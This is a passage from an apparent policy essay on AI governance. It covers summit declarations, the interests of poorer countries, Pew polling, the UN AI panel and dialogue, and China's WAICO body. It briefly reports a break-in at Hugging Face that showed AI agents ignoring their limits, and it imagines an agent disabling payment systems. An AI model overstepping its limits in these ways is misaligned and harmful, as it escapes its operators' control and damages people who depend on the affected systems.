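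The first premise is plainly true. The second, that talk of catastrophe was crowding out present harms, is harder to assess, but the declarations offer a rough test. If it were true, dropping that talk should have made room for those harms. Paris did give more space to jobs, energy and access. But the New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, bias, discrimination or privacy, all of which governments had included in some form at Bletchley Park. The change of subject helped access to AI but not the data labellers in Nairobi, and a declaration in which governments mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes would have been little use to them anyway.

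The third premise has become weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face, which was far from an extinction event but showed that agents can ignore limits. Uncertainty about a danger also doesn't settle how much attention it deserves, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the precaution. Kratsios reminded his audience that an American rule on AI exports, which Joe Biden's administration drew up and Trump repealed, had put India in what he called a "supposed second tier". India had good reason to resent the rule, but its main purpose was to keep advanced chips away from rivals rather than to keep AI under control. Limits on open-weight models would also hurt poorer countries, because free models are often the best ones they can afford. But compulsory tests for the handful of companies with the most powerful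 models would do these countries very little harm.

### Sharing a catastrophe without a say in it

Poorer countries would also suffer in a catastrophe they had no part in causing. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, and several colleagues make a similar argument in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for a Canadian research institute.

India and Africa together have more than a third of the world's people, so they would suffer more than a third of the deaths in a disaster that spared nobody, though most of the profits from the technology would have gone elsewhere. A smaller disaster might hit them harder than it hit America. For example, an AI agent that disabled payment systems worldwide would do more lasting damage where banks and hospitals had fewer engineers to repair them.

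Gebru and Miceli could fairly answer that a seat at a summit would not give Kenya any power over a laboratory in San Francisco, which has been true of the summits so far. But poorer countries do have some power, because more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, according to Kratsios. Governments that acted together could make safety tests a condition of reaching those customers. They would have more influence if they asked for decent pay for data workers and proof that agents obey their operators together, since the two demands don't conflict.

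### Public concern and government positions

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and about 5,000 Americans. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were mainly excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea, the lowest share. Pew did not include China, where the polls described earlier found far more optimism than in America.

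These figures are a poor predictor of what governments sign. South Koreans were the least concerned, yet their government hosted the summit that produced the strongest language on loss of control. Americans and Italians were about equally concerned, but Italy signed the Paris statement and the United States refused.

The American case is especially clear because Pew has asked the same question for years. It found that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in 2023, when the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, and 50% were in 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Public opinion had hardly changed, but voters had elected a different president, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

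Few people choose a government because of its AI policy, so ministers can safely follow their industries, armies or allies rather than public opinion. In authoritarian states, people cannot vote on AI policy at all. Pew's question is also vague. Someone might be concerned about AI in daily life because of a child's homework, a call-centre job or a threat to human survival, and these worries call for different policies. A poll on whether AI might escape human control could match government positions better, though the American case would probably still be hard to explain. Pew also conducted its interviews before the break-ins of summer 2026.

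### The United Nations panel and dialogue

By signing the Paris statement, governments also reaffirmed support for two United Nations bodies. The UN had proposed both in September 2024, and its General Assembly set out how they would work in an August 2025 resolution.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and report every year, but do not tell governments what to do. The UN uses roughly the same arrangement for climate science. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described the panel's aim partly in terms of human control, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer.

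The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, first held in July 2026. Kratsios had already said in New Delhi that it was one of the meetings that spread fear.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The resolution lists human oversight among the subjects for the Dialogue but does not mention loss of control. Neither body can inspect a company or forbid a model. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, adds that they cannot make binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

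The panel could still be useful to countries without AI laboratories. A ministry in Nairobi now has to choose between what Anthropic says about its models, what Chinese newspapers say about Anthropic, and what the US government says about both. An independent assessment would give it a more reliable source. But the panel works from existing research, and much of the best evidence about the most powerful models is held by the companies that built them.

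### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more had signed by the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

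Xi presented the organisation as a response to the call of developing countries. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". These memberships are a poor guide to ideology, since Brazil also signed at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi.

Any state may apply to join WAICO. Magliveras doubts that many Western states will, and thinks China is mainly interested in Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. He also asks how the UN could ignore WAICO's work if WAICO ever drafted its own rules, since China might by then have dozens of countries supporting a common text.

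The agreement gives WAICO a Secretariat and a Council, which makes decisions. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If all 37 signatories became members, a quorum would be 25, and 17 votes would be enough if all 25 voted. But the agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. With only three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could carry a decision if the other abstained. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

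WAICO's members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the body that coordinates international mail. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates the rules the company has to follow.

WAICO's main tasks are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help countries acquire skills, encourage open-source development and coordinate rules and technical standards. Like the UN bodies, it is limited to civilian uses. One of its four stated purposes is to address AI's risks together, but Magliveras's account of the agreement describes those risks only in general terms and does not mention loss of control. None of the functions he describes would let WAICO test a company's model or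 order its withdrawal, but the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so its members could create one to test models.
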